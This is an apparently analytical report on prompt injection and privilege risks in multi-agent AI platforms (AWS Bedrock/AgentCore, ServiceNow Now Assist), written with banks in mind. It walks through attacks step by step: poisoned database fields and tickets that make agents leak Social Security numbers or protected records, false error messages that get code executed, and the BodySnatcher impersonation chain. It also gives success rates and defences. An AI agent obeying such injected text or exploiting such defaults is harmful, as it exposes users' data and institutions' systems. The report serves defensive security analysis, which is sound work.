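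When a vendor hosts the agents, the vendor is usually the customer in AWS's terms, because it holds the AWS account. With agentOS, for example, the customer would be Fiserv. The bank may be unable to see whether a guardrail is attached, let alone attach one. The same division applies after an attack. According to AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS responds to incidents in the Bedrock service, and the customer responds to incidents on its own side. A bank would therefore have to agree with its vendor on who investigates a false entry that an agent made with valid permissions.

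### AgentCore and its default roles

Customers who move from Bedrock Agents to AgentCore cannot transfer all of these settings. Guardrails still work, but AgentCore has no direct equivalent of the pre-processing step. One agent can call another as a tool, but routing between agents is not straightforward. Full multi-agent collaboration requires customers to write their own code, which also makes them responsible for more of the security. Because of these differences, Unit 42's method for detecting the mode and reaching a sub-agent does not work unchanged on AgentCore.

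The AgentCore starter toolkit, a command-line program for setting up an agent quickly, can automatically create the agent's role, the set of permissions under which the agent runs. Unit 42's main AgentCore finding was that this role covered resources across the whole AWS account, not just the agent's own. It called this "Agent God Mode".

The attack starts from an agent that the attacker has already compromised. The role lets that agent download the packaged software of any other agent in the account. In one such package, the researchers found a configuration file containing the identifier of the other agent's memory, which an attacker can use to read that agent's stored conversations or plant false ones. The role also lets the compromised agent start any other agent and run code through tools that may have stronger permissions than its own. The attacker can therefore move laterally from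 the first agent without having to deceive another model.

*AgentCore or AgentSore*, by another security company, Mitigant, also describes the account-wide role and four ways to exploit it. Neither report describes access to other AWS customers' accounts. But if a vendor keeps agents for several institutions in a single account with these default roles, an attacker who compromised one bank's agent could read the memory of another bank's agent.

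Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS in November 2025, and AWS provided clarifications in January 2026. AWS agreed that the automatically created roles do not follow the principle of least privilege and said they "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to the documentation that the roles are for development and testing. Unit 42 does not report that AWS narrowed the roles. Toolkit defaults can easily stay in use after the trial they were meant for, particularly when a small team turns a successful demonstration into a service. AWS advises customers to base narrower permissions on records of what each agent has used, and to set a limit that later changes cannot exceed.

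Narrow roles also limit the damage from an attack that bypasses the model. According to BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, someone with one specific permission in an AWS account can run commands alongside an agent and read the credentials of its role. The guardrail cannot stop these commands because they never reach the model. BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged access, found that AWS's ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore includes this permission. AWS recommends granting the permission only to those who need to run commands directly. CloudTrail, the AWS log of account activity, does not record the calls that run these commands by default, although a separate log keeps the text of commands sent to agents.

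### Flaws in Amazon's own software

AWS has also disclosed flaws in AgentCore software that did not depend on the permissions a customer chose. AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), published in March, reports that older versions of the starter toolkit did not verify who owned a storage location, so an outsider could insert code while a customer was building an agent. Version 0.1.13 fixed the problem, but customers with an older version had to install the update themselves.

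AWS's *CVE-2026-11393* (2026) describes a flaw, disclosed in June, in the program that imports agents from Bedrock Agents into AgentCore. The program copied the description of a sub-agent's role into new code without properly handling certain quotation marks, so someone with access to the same AWS account could write a description that became part of that code. Developers can fix this bug completely, unlike prompt injection.

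The flaw closest to Unit 42's ticket attack became public in August. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) concerns the AgentCore harness, the managed software that runs an agent's cycle of model and tool calls. A signed-in user could craft a request that made the harness run one of the agent's tools without calling the model or applying the associated security controls. The possible damage was limited to the tools configured for that agent. An attacker would not have needed to persuade the agent, as Unit 42 did with the solar agent. Under Amazon's own terms, Amazon was responsible for securing the harness.

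## OMNI-LEAK and related experiments: how often injection succeeds

Unit 42 got a supervisor agent on Amazon Bedrock to pass an injected instruction to a sub-agent, but did not measure how often this works. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a related attack succeeds, one in which the attacker never signs in to the system. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and Toyota Motor Europe, built a small staff-records system and ran the attack thousands of times on five language models.

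### How the OMNI-LEAK attack works

The system has a supervisor agent and two sub-agents. The SQL agent turns a question in ordinary language into a database query and reports the answer. The notification agent writes and sends emails. The database has a public table, which includes each employee's department, and a private table with their Social Security numbers. The SQL agent can open the private table only when the user is authorized to see it. For other users, it cannot even detect that the table exists, so an unauthorized attacker cannot get the numbers by typing instructions into the system.

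The attacker instead puts text into a department-name field in the public table. Naik and colleagues don't specify how it gets there, but suggest it could come from a junior employee who can edit the table, or from a customer complaint that the company's software files automatically. Later, an employee with access to the private table asks a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in. The SQL agent reads the public table, and the attacker's text causes it to fetch all the Social Security numbers as well. It returns them to the supervisor agent with an instruction to email them to a specified address. The supervisor agent passes both to the notification agent, which sends the email.

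The researchers wrote ten such texts. Some claimed that the request could not proceed without the numbers, some cited an audit rule, and others demanded a fixed format for the answer. Each text had one version with the exact database command, for an attacker who knows the table names, and one without it. With five harmless questions, three database sizes and ten repetitions, the experiment came to 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the correct numbers arrived at the attacker's address.

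| Model | Runs per successful leak, attacker knows the table names | Runs per successful leak, attacker does not know them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, no leaks with the others | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

The ranges cover the three database sizes, which made little difference. For GPT-4.1 mini with the largest database, the paper gives both 9 and 13 in the last column. GPT-4.1 leaked the numbers in about 2% to 3% of runs when the attacker did not know the table names. All five questions were about departments, so the SQL agent was likely to read the poisoned field. In a real company, many questions would not require reading that field.

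Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in the email version of the experiment, but not in a variant without the notification agent. In that variant, the injected text told the SQL agent to copy the private numbers into the public table. When the text included the table names, Claude Sonnet 4 did so about once in every 9 to 15 runs. An institution that had tested only the email version would have thought the model safe. The researchers hypothesise that the model's training had taught it to recognise suspicious emails.

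The sub-agents' model also seemed to matter more than the supervisor's. With Claude Sonnet 4 as supervisor and GPT-4.1 mini in the sub-agents, the attack succeeded once in 6 to 16 runs. With the models swapped, it succeeded at most once in 84 runs. In the first setup, GPT-4.1 mini had reworded the injected instruction so that Claude Sonnet 4 no longer treated it as suspicious. Paraphrasing can hinder the attacker on Bedrock, but here it helped. A vendor that uses cheaper models for the sub-agents that read outside text may therefore lose much of the protection of a strong supervisor model.

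With the medium-sized database, GPT-4.1 answered 98% of the harmless questions correctly without an attack and about 64% with one. Employees might notice the strange answers, but the attacker could already have the data by then.

### Why access control did not stop the leak

Every agent in the experiment kept to its own permissions. The SQL agent read the private table for an employee who was entitled to see it, and the notification agent sent an email, as designed. The access rules controlled who could read the table but not where the data could go afterwards. The attacker had no access to the table and used the employee's access through the agents, which makes the agents confused deputies.

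AWS's narrower tokens, which name both the user and the agent, would not have prevented this on their own. They would have recorded that the SQL agent read the private table for this employee, who was allowed to read it. A token limited to the public table would have prevented it, since finding Mark's department doesn't require Social Security numbers. But something other than the deceived model would have to work out that limit from the question before the SQL agent reads any data.

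Simpler restrictions would have stopped particular versions of the attack. A notification agent that could send email only to company addresses could not have sent the numbers to the attacker's mailbox, and an SQL agent with read-only access to the database could not have copied them into the public table. Naik and colleagues did not test any defences, but they recommend checking data on entry, monitoring messages between agents, and alerting a person to suspicious activity.

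In the reconciliation example, an attacker could use a transfer's reference line the same way as the department name, because the ledger agent reads that line when a clerk with broad rights asks about unmatched payments.

### An earlier attack with false error messages

Almost a year before OMNI-LEAK, *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested attacks on the reports that agents use to coordinate their work. The laboratory tests covered three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT.

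In the simplest version, a user asks the system to show the contents of a file, in which the attacker has written a false error message claiming that the file must be run as a program to open. A sub-agent reports this to the supervisor agent, which tells another agent to run the file so that it can complete the user's task. The program then gives the attacker remote control of the computer. Triedman and colleagues also call this a confused-deputy problem, because the attacker's request reaches the supervisor agent as a report from a trusted sub-agent.

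When the attack came from a webpage, it succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs on average, depending on the framework and the type of supervisor. (Averaging the rates by model gives a higher 67% to 77% for AutoGen, so the published range is approximate.) One combination with GPT-4o mini failed every time. Older injection texts, which simply order the model to do something else, succeeded in 0% to 1% of runs on the same systems. A vendor that tested its product only with well-known injections could therefore have missed this attack.

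Refusals by individual agents did not always stop the attack. In one run, one agent refused to write the malicious code, a second wrote it with a comment warning against executing it, and a third executed it.

### Fourteen routes into a six-agent system

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a system closer to a bank's work. It analyses financial documents with six agents: a supervisor, four specialists for retrieval, code, analysis and compliance, and one for the final output. They tested 14 attack routes in four categories, with 50 injected texts for each route, and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope.

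| Where the attack enters | Routes | Success with standing instructions only | Success with the best single defence | Success with all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 8.4% (checks on messages) | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs and descriptions | 4 | 43% | 9.5% (checks on messages) | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 2.8% (signatures) | 1.2% |
| The supervisor agent's coordination | 3 | 28% | 4.5% (anomaly detection) | 3.4% |

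User input was the least successful entry point. There, the attacker could override the supervisor agent's instructions, imitate a system message or change the task midway. Poisoned documents were the most successful, working in 48% of attempts, followed by instructions in responses from an outside programming interface (API) at 44%, poisoned tool descriptions at 42% and altered data formats at 38%.

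The attacker could exploit communication between agents by planting instructions in one agent's reply, imitating a system message, requesting work from an agent outside the intended chain, or making a reply so long that it pushed the receiving agent's instructions out of its context window. In Paul and Nandy's last category, cascading attacks, a local compromise affects the whole system. For example, the supervisor agent might send a compliance task to the code agent, combine corrupted results, or fail to stop a compromised job.

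These rates are high partly because Paul and Nandy tested each route on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest of the three rates. All three models were old by 2026. With 50 texts per route, a rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the order of the routes within a category could be due to chance.

#### The four defences and their cost

The first defence gives every message between agents a cryptographic signature and a record of its origin. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but a deceived agent can still sign its messages. In the reconciliation example, the documents agent would sign its summary even if the summary contained a false approval from an email. Paul and Nandy say the fall from 31% to 2.8% occurred because injected text cannot forge a signature. This explains the protection against forged messages better than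 the protection against deceived agents. The record of origin could help with deceived agents if ordinary code rejected any approval that came from outside.

The second defence checks the format and length of every message that enters or leaves an agent, looks for hidden instructions, and has a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of jobs with 15 messages would have at least one false alarm. The third defence restricts each agent's tools through infrastructure that the model cannot change. It stopped every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool, but injection through tool outputs fell only from 43% to 34%, because an attacker can still misuse the agent's permitted tools.

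The fourth defence monitors for unusual communication patterns and caught 84% of cascading attacks. It runs alongside the agents without delaying them, so a warning might come after a payment has left the bank.

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the combined rates for the four categories by the number of routes gives about 3.2%, and they do not reconcile the two figures. The defences added 225 milliseconds (4.7%) to a 4.8-second job, a delay that hardly matters for a bank. Maintaining the rules and dealing with false alarms would probably be a larger burden because of the staff time involved.

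### Defences against attackers who adapt

Paul and Nandy revised their texts to get past the agents' standing instructions, but they did not revise them again to get past the four defences, as a real attacker could. In *IterInject* (2026), a program rewrote failed injections using feedback from the agent. Across four models and 992 test cases, the original texts succeeded in 19 cases (2%), which is all that a test with fixed texts would have measured. After revision, the number rose to 635 (64%).

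#### Filters

A filter can check text before the model reads it or check what the model produces. Google's defences for Gemini include classifiers for injected instructions and filters for suspicious web addresses. Attackers may still get past the classifiers by rewording an instruction.

Output filters can be more reliable when they search for something precisely defined. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which examined each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter would suit the Social Security numbers in OMNI-LEAK, which have a recognisable format, but would be much less useful against a false ledger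 entry, which looks like any other entry.

#### Separating instructions from data

Developers can mark which text in a prompt is trusted, but the markers are also just text, and the model can ignore them. Developers can also repeat the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on task. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past both methods in more than 95% of cases. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks against the first method and 178 against the second.

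*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of some of these defences generally made the mistake of designing them around a fixed set of handwritten attacks and testing them on the same kind of attack. Training a model on known attacks has a similar weakness, because the model may not recognise new ones.

#### Limits on information flow

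A stricter approach controls where data can go, whatever the model decides. Software outside the model labels each piece of data by its source and sensitivity, and the labels carry over to anything derived from it. Before a tool call, the software checks the labels against fixed rules. Microsoft's FIDES uses this approach, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a deterministic way to prevent indirect injection. In OMNI-LEAK, such a rule could have stopped the email because it sent private data to an outside address.

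Useful work often needs information flows that a strict rule forbids, such as using another bank's email to correct a ledger. The bank could let only an amount and an account number pass from the email to the ledger agent. This would keep out hidden instructions, but the amount could still be false, so the bank would also need to check it against the settlement file. Someone has to write and maintain such exceptions for every kind of task.

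#### Human approval

A person who can see what an agent is about to do can stop a harmful action that every other defence has missed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested attacks that also hide themselves from the user. In one scenario, a marketing email makes an assistant mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user sees a normal-looking list of urgent emails. The full log would reveal the change, but such logs are often too long for people to check.

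A bank clerk should therefore base approval on the actual account, amount and source document, not the agent's description of them. Even then, a clerk who approves hundreds of correct entries a day may stop looking closely. Approval works best for a few serious actions, such as payments to new accounts.

### What newer models have changed

The best current models resist ordinary injections much better than those in the early experiments. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By July 2026, the rate against Claude Opus 5 was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for up to 15, according to figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% within 15 attempts,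 so the improvement varies widely between developers.

These tests used single agents, and none repeated Triedman's attack or OMNI-LEAK on the newer models. The Opus 5 figures also come from its developer, Anthropic. The test results make the 45% to 64% range in Triedman's experiment a poor estimate for a current product, but they do not provide a new estimate.

Attackers can also use newer models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 16 cooperating agents search for working injections, with up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked another copy of itself, the defending copy resisted every attempt in 87 scenarios after 150 tries and in 66 after all 320. The same model had resisted three weaker Gemini attackers in every scenario for 150 tries. When a better attacking model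 comes out, a bank's agent can therefore become easier to attack even if the bank changes nothing. Three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each resisted the attacks in only one scenario.

Kurakin and colleagues made the test harder for the defending models by switching off Google's defences around the Gemini models and by injecting mostly harmless tool calls, which made the attacks harder for a model to recognise. In a smaller test on an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, they left those defences on, and the injections still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios with 25 tries at each.

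### Why a success rate is not a yearly breach rate

An attack success rate depends on how the researchers define an attempt and the attacker's goal. In the competition, an attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro had to cause the harmful action, and usually also hide it from the user, to count as a success. About 16% of attempts caused the action, but only about half of those met the other criteria, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For a bank trying to prevent losses, the 16% rate is more relevant.

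The agent's setting affects the success rate just as much. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. A bank therefore cannot use the coding result to estimate the risk to an agent that reads email.

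*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) separately reports the share of cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this share is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 63% when p is 1% and N is 100. A low success rate per attempt can therefore still be a serious risk for an agent that reads thousands of messages.

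But real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test with particularly strong attacks in which the success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula would predict about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks always succeeded in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the other 99, the average success rate would be 1% after one attempt on each scenario and still 1% after a hundred.

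An attacker that learns from earlier tries can push the result in the other direction. Gemini 4 Argon failed in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries. At a constant chance per try, it would have failed in about 26% within 320, but it failed in 34%. The difference fits an attacker that improves with each try, though with only 100 scenarios, chance could explain some of it.

To turn a success rate into a yearly breach rate, a bank would also need to know how many attempts it faces, how many reach an agent, and how many successful injections get past its later checks. In an invented example, attackers send a bank 50 injected emails a year, 40% reach the documents agent, 1% of those deceive it, and a quarter of the resulting false entries get past the ledger checks. The bank could then expect 0.05 false entries a year, or one every twenty years. With 5,000 emails, it could expect five a year. A bank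 building a real loss model would have no reliable count of the injected emails to start from.

In an example from Naik and colleagues, a leak rate of 1 in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This holds if every employee makes one query a day, every query reads the poisoned record, and every employee can see the private table. Few companies would meet all three conditions. Dziemian and colleagues are more careful, describing their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single attempt, because their attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause.

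Attempts at different institutions are not independent either. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on other models, where 44% to 81% worked, depending on the model. An attacker could therefore develop an injection on a rented model and send it to many banks at once. If those banks use the same vendor, they may go several years without a successful injection and then have many on the same day.

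## ServiceNow: default trust between agents and a shared secret

ServiceNow sells a platform that organisations use to automate routine work, such as handling requests for IT help. When an employee files a ticket, the platform sends it to the right team, tracks the work and can make changes in connected systems. Each customer has its own installation, called an instance. ServiceNow hosts many instances, and some customers host their own.

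According to SecurityBrief, 8,400 businesses use ServiceNow, including a large share of the Fortune 500. TechTarget's *ServiceNow touts AI governance for its Autonomous Workforce* reports that the city of Raleigh, North Carolina, and the American health company CVS Health were early testers of ServiceNow's unsupervised help-desk agents in 2026. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that customers also keep health records, financial data and internal notes on the platform. A help-desk system can therefore hold data as sensitive as that in a bank's core system.

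In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the security company AppOmni, found two ways to misuse ServiceNow's agents. AppOmni published one in November 2025 and the other, which it named BodySnatcher, in January 2026. Costello carried out both attacks as tests, and AppOmni names no customer that suffered either.

### How Now Assist agents find each other

Now Assist is ServiceNow's name for its generative AI features, including its agents. Now Assist agents can find each other even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. AppOmni calls this agent discovery. On Amazon Bedrock, by contrast, a developer links each sub-agent to a supervisor agent by hand. In Now Assist, two background components do the supervisor agent's work. The AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and delegates tasks, and the Orchestrator looks for the agent best suited to each task. An agent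 that gets stuck can request help from the Orchestrator, according to ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents*.

One agent can recruit another if the language model supports discovery, both agents belong to the same team, and the second agent is marked as discoverable. In 2025 all three conditions held by default. Both models that customers could choose as the default supported discovery, and publishing agents to the same chat assistant put them in one team and made them discoverable. An administrator who published a ticket-sorting agent and, months later, a record-changing agent could connect the two without intending to.

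By default, an agent runs with the identity and permissions of the user who started it. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that a separate access list controls who may start an agent but not what it does afterwards. This becomes dangerous when the agent reads text from someone with fewer permissions than the user.

### The two-ticket attack

Costello published two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One could read incident tickets and sorted them into categories. The other, the Record Management agent, could also create and change tickets. He then created an ordinary user account that could file tickets but not read other people's.

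As this user, Costello filed a ticket with instructions in its description for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy the description of a second, protected ticket into this one before finishing its task, and to look for other agents if it couldn't do this alone. When the administrator had the sorting agent process the new ticket, the agents used the administrator's rights to read the protected ticket and copied its contents into the new one, where the ordinary user could read them.

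This attack is a second-order prompt injection. As in OMNI-LEAK, the access rules didn't control where the data went after an authorised read. A temporary worker at a hospital could use the same method to read a ticket about a colleague's medical leave. If an institution turns messages from a public web form into tickets, the attacker would not need to work there.

In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. On an instance that could send email, he also sent data out of the platform. AppOmni gives no success rate for any of these attacks.

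ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. The July 2025 version of ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* describes a feature that detects and logs attempts and can optionally block them. AppOmni does not state whether Costello had chosen blocking, so his result is weak evidence about how well blocking works.

The attack also depends on the agents' tools running without approval. AppOmni recommends supervised mode, in which the user confirms each action, for any tool that changes records or sends email. One system setting, off by default, can override this by making all of an agent's tools run autonomously if any of them does. ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management* states that customers must duplicate a ready-made workflow before they can run its agents autonomously. So although the default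 settings connected the agents, some customers would also have had to choose autonomous mode for the attack to work.

### ServiceNow's reply

ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended. The company did not treat the behaviour as a vulnerability, but it updated its documentation to explain the risk. AdExchanger reported that the company also emailed customers about communication between agents and left discovery on by default.

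ServiceNow has a reasonable argument for discovery. Single-task agents tend to be more reliable than one agent that does everything, but they are much less useful if an administrator has to connect every pair by hand. Costello accepts that the feature has value but thinks it should be off by default. He told AdExchanger that only a human in the loop would really fix the problem, but conceded that this would undercut the automation.

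His case for changing the default seems stronger than ServiceNow's case for keeping it. Customers who want discovery can switch it on in a few minutes, but those who have never heard of it won't know to switch it off, and AppOmni found that many administrators did not know the components behind it existed. AWS handled AgentCore's broad default roles in much the same way, with a warning in the documentation.

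To reduce the risk, AppOmni advises customers to split agents into small teams, each with only the agents needed for one kind of task. A deceived sorting agent then cannot reach an agent that changes records, though it may still misuse its own team's capabilities.

Another option is role masking, which limits an agent to the user's roles that are also on an approved list. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* explains that without masking, the agent inherits every role the user has. If the approved list left out the administrator role, an agent could not use that role to promote an attacker. Masking would probably not have stopped the copying between tickets, because an agent that manages tickets needs a role that can read and change them.

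ServiceNow has since strengthened one default. By March 2026, its documentation on prompt injection gave "block and log" as the standard response to a detected attack. Detection was on for most Now Assist functions, but customers still had to configure it for functions they had built themselves. ServiceNow does not link the new default to AppOmni's report. In a separate update, it made access settings a required step in agent setup. According to Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, an administrator now has to choose who can use the agent and whose identity it uses, though the user's identity is still the default.

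AppOmni also had a product to sell. On 19 November 2025 it announced AgentGuard, which monitors ServiceNow's agents and blocks injections (AppOmni, 2025), and it promotes the product in its article about the attack. Since ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, this commercial interest is more a reason to doubt how urgent AppOmni says the problem is than to doubt its technical findings.

### BodySnatcher: acting as any user with an email address

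BodySnatcher began in Virtual Agent, a chatbot that ServiceNow offered before it had AI agents. Virtual Agent follows fixed scripts for tasks such as resetting a password. Employees can use it from outside programs such as Slack, which pass their messages to it through a programming interface.

The platform then must check whether the outside program may connect and identify which employee is writing. It does both with a record called a provider. The provider holds a secret, in effect the program's password, and a rule for linking the program's user to a ServiceNow account.

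When ServiceNow added AI agents, it supplied new providers so that other companies' agents could communicate with its own. AppOmni found that these providers used the same secret at every customer, that the secret never changed, and that their linking rule required only an email address, without a password or a second factor such as a code from a phone. Anyone who knew the secret could therefore write to the chatbot as any employee whose email address they knew, at any institution where these providers were active.

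Costello considered these two faults fairly minor on their own. An attacker could pose as an administrator and ask support staff to create an account, but the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. The chatbot could do only what its scripts allowed.

The AI agents made the faults far more serious. Costello discovered an internal script that ran agents, which customers could not open in ServiceNow's design tool. A user with the right permissions could run any active agent through this script, even though it was generally thought that an agent had to be deployed to a channel before anyone could use it outside testing. ServiceNow's intended entry point for outside agents required a sign-in, but the chatbot's interface led to the same script without one.

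Costello combined these weaknesses in five steps:

1. The attacker contacts the chatbot's interface with the shared secret and an administrator's email address. The platform links the conversation to the administrator's account.
2. The attacker uses the internal script to start the Record Management agent. ServiceNow had supplied this agent to every customer under the same identifier, so the attacker needs no inside knowledge of the institution.
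3. The attacker tells the agent to create a new user and give it the administrator role. Both orders go in one message, because the attacker cannot see the agent's replies and would not learn the new user's identifier.
4. The agent asks for confirmation before each change. The attacker confirms, still under the administrator's name.
5. The attacker sets a password for the new account through the ordinary "forgot password" page and signs in as an administrator.

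In this attack, the agent follows an order that appears to come from an administrator, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have carried it out. The confirmation step that AppOmni recommends as a defense against the two-ticket attack also fails here, because the attacker gives the confirmation.

Requiring employees to sign in through the institution's central login service would not have been enough either. Costello points out that the attacker could tell the agent to allow direct sign-in, or to create a new interface that needs no sign-in.

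### Severity, repair and exploitation

MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, written by ServiceNow, gives it a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-12420*, a Croatian listing, gives 9.8, apparently under an older version of the scoring system. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far but offers no comparison to support the ranking.

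AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by replacing the providers' credentials and removing the Record Management agent, and emailed customers the same day. The public record followed more than ten weeks later, on 12 January 2026, which gave customers time to update before the details came out. The removed agent was also the stronger one in the two-ticket test, though customers can build similar agents themselves.

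The Hacker News' *ServiceNow Patches Critical AI Platform Flaw Allowing Unauthenticated User Impersonation* (2026) reports that ServiceNow updated most hosted instances itself and gave the fix to partners and self-hosted customers. AppOmni tells all cloud-hosted customers that they don't need to act, but MITRE's record also lists hosted customers "with unique configurations" among those who received an update to apply. Customers with such configurations should check that they have at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents and version 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API.

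ServiceNow knew of no exploitation against its customers, according to the advisory quoted by Red Hot Cyber. In January 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Nothing suggests that either statement is wrong, but a successful attack would have looked like an administrator's work, so some victims might not have noticed it.

### Customer settings and vendor repairs

Customers could prevent the two-ticket attack by changing their own settings, though ServiceNow had chosen the defaults for thousands of them. Only ServiceNow could replace the secret behind BodySnatcher. A customer could still have interrupted Costello's version of that attack by requiring a second factor for the providers or switching off the Record Management agent. Few customers would have had a reason to do either, since they did not know that they shared a secret with every other customer or that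 an undeployed agent could run.

ServiceNow's classification of the two problems affected what customers did next. When a flaw has a CVE number, an institution's security staff get a severity score, a list of fixed versions and a clear task. A risky default is described in a paragraph of the documentation, which someone has to read, understand and compare with the institution's own agents. A bank that had installed every update could still have been open to the two-ticket attack a year later.

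BodySnatcher also shows both the benefit and the risk of central hosting. ServiceNow protected most hosted customers within a week, but it had given every customer the same secret. An attacker who learned the secret could have tried to break into many institutions in one night without first stealing anything from them, whereas the Salesloft Drift attackers used stolen tokens. A serious attack before the repair could have caused correlated losses across institutions.

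The benefit of hosting was clearer with a later flaw, which ServiceNow fixed sooner for hosted customers than for self-hosted ones. In early April 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber reported CVE-2026-6875, which let an outsider run code on a ServiceNow instance without signing in. According to Help Net Security's *ServiceNow pre-auth RCE exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-6875)* (2026), ServiceNow updated hosted instances the next day, but self-hosted customers did not get the fix until the week of the public disclosure on 13 July. The Hacker News' *Critical ServiceNow AI Platform Flaw Exploited for Unauthenticated Code Execution* (2026) dates the patches to June. By either date, self-hosted customers waited at least two months longer.

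Attack attempts began on 17 July, four days after the disclosure. ServiceNow said it had no evidence that the activity involved instances it hosts. An institution that hosts the platform itself to keep control of its data therefore has to be able to install an urgent update within days. It may also receive that update long after the customers whose instances the vendor hosts.

### What a customer could have detected

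Both attacks would have left traces in the customer's own instance. The June 2026 version of ServiceNow's *Configure Now Assist AI agents* describes a record for each agent run with its tasks, messages and tool calls. In BodySnatcher, the internal script also created such a record. Neither AppOmni article shows what a victim's complete logs would contain, so the table below is partly inference.

| Trace | Two-ticket attack | BodySnatcher |
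|---|---|---|
| The attacker's text | In the ticket's description, under the attacker's own account | In the conversation, under the administrator's name |
| The agents' activity | A request to sort a ticket leads to changes in a record | An agent runs through a provider that the institution may never have used |
| Changes to data | One ticket suddenly contains text from another | A new user appears and receives the administrator role |
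| The apparent culprit | The administrator who asked for the sorting | An administrator who did nothing |

AppOmni's main advice for detecting the two-ticket attack is to compare the original request with the tools the agents used. For example, sorting a ticket should not require reading an unrelated one. A program can make this comparison for every run, but a person reading the log could easily miss one odd update because a help desk changes tickets all day. The attacker's text stays in a ticket under the attacker's account unless someone deletes it, so investigators could use it to identify them.

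Costello's version of BodySnatcher, which created a new administrator account, would have been easier to notice than an attack that only copied data. New administrator accounts are rare, and an institution can set an alert for each one. The administrator whose name appeared in the log could then say that the request was not theirs. An attacker who only wanted to copy data would not need a new account, and the log would show an administrator reading records, which administrators do anyway. Only ServiceNow could search all its hosted instances for suspicious use of the shared secret. A single bank could see only its own part of a wider attack.

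Knowing which agents were active was another useful precaution, because BodySnatcher could reach agents that nobody used any more. ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, its tool for managing agents, lists those idle for more than 90 days. In a survey of over 3,700 security leaders that ServiceNow published in October 2026, 57% said they had a complete record of their agents in production, and 29% had found unregistered agents there. Only 19% could see more than 90% of their agents in real time. These figures are only a rough guide, because ServiceNow sells software for this problem and respondents may have understood the questions differently.

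The platform's log can still name the wrong person. On 30 November 2026 the security company Varonis published research on how a user with limited roles could take over an administrator's session. According to a Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *Varonis報告：ServiceNow AI Platformの深刻なセッション乗っ取り脆弱性*, the attacker hides code in a ticket template or behind a Now Assist button and waits for an administrator to use it. The log then attributes the attacker's actions to the administrator. ServiceNow had fixed a related flaw earlier that month and reported no known exploitation. Templates can still read information about the person using them, which ServiceNow regards as intended.

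## Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens and hundreds of customers

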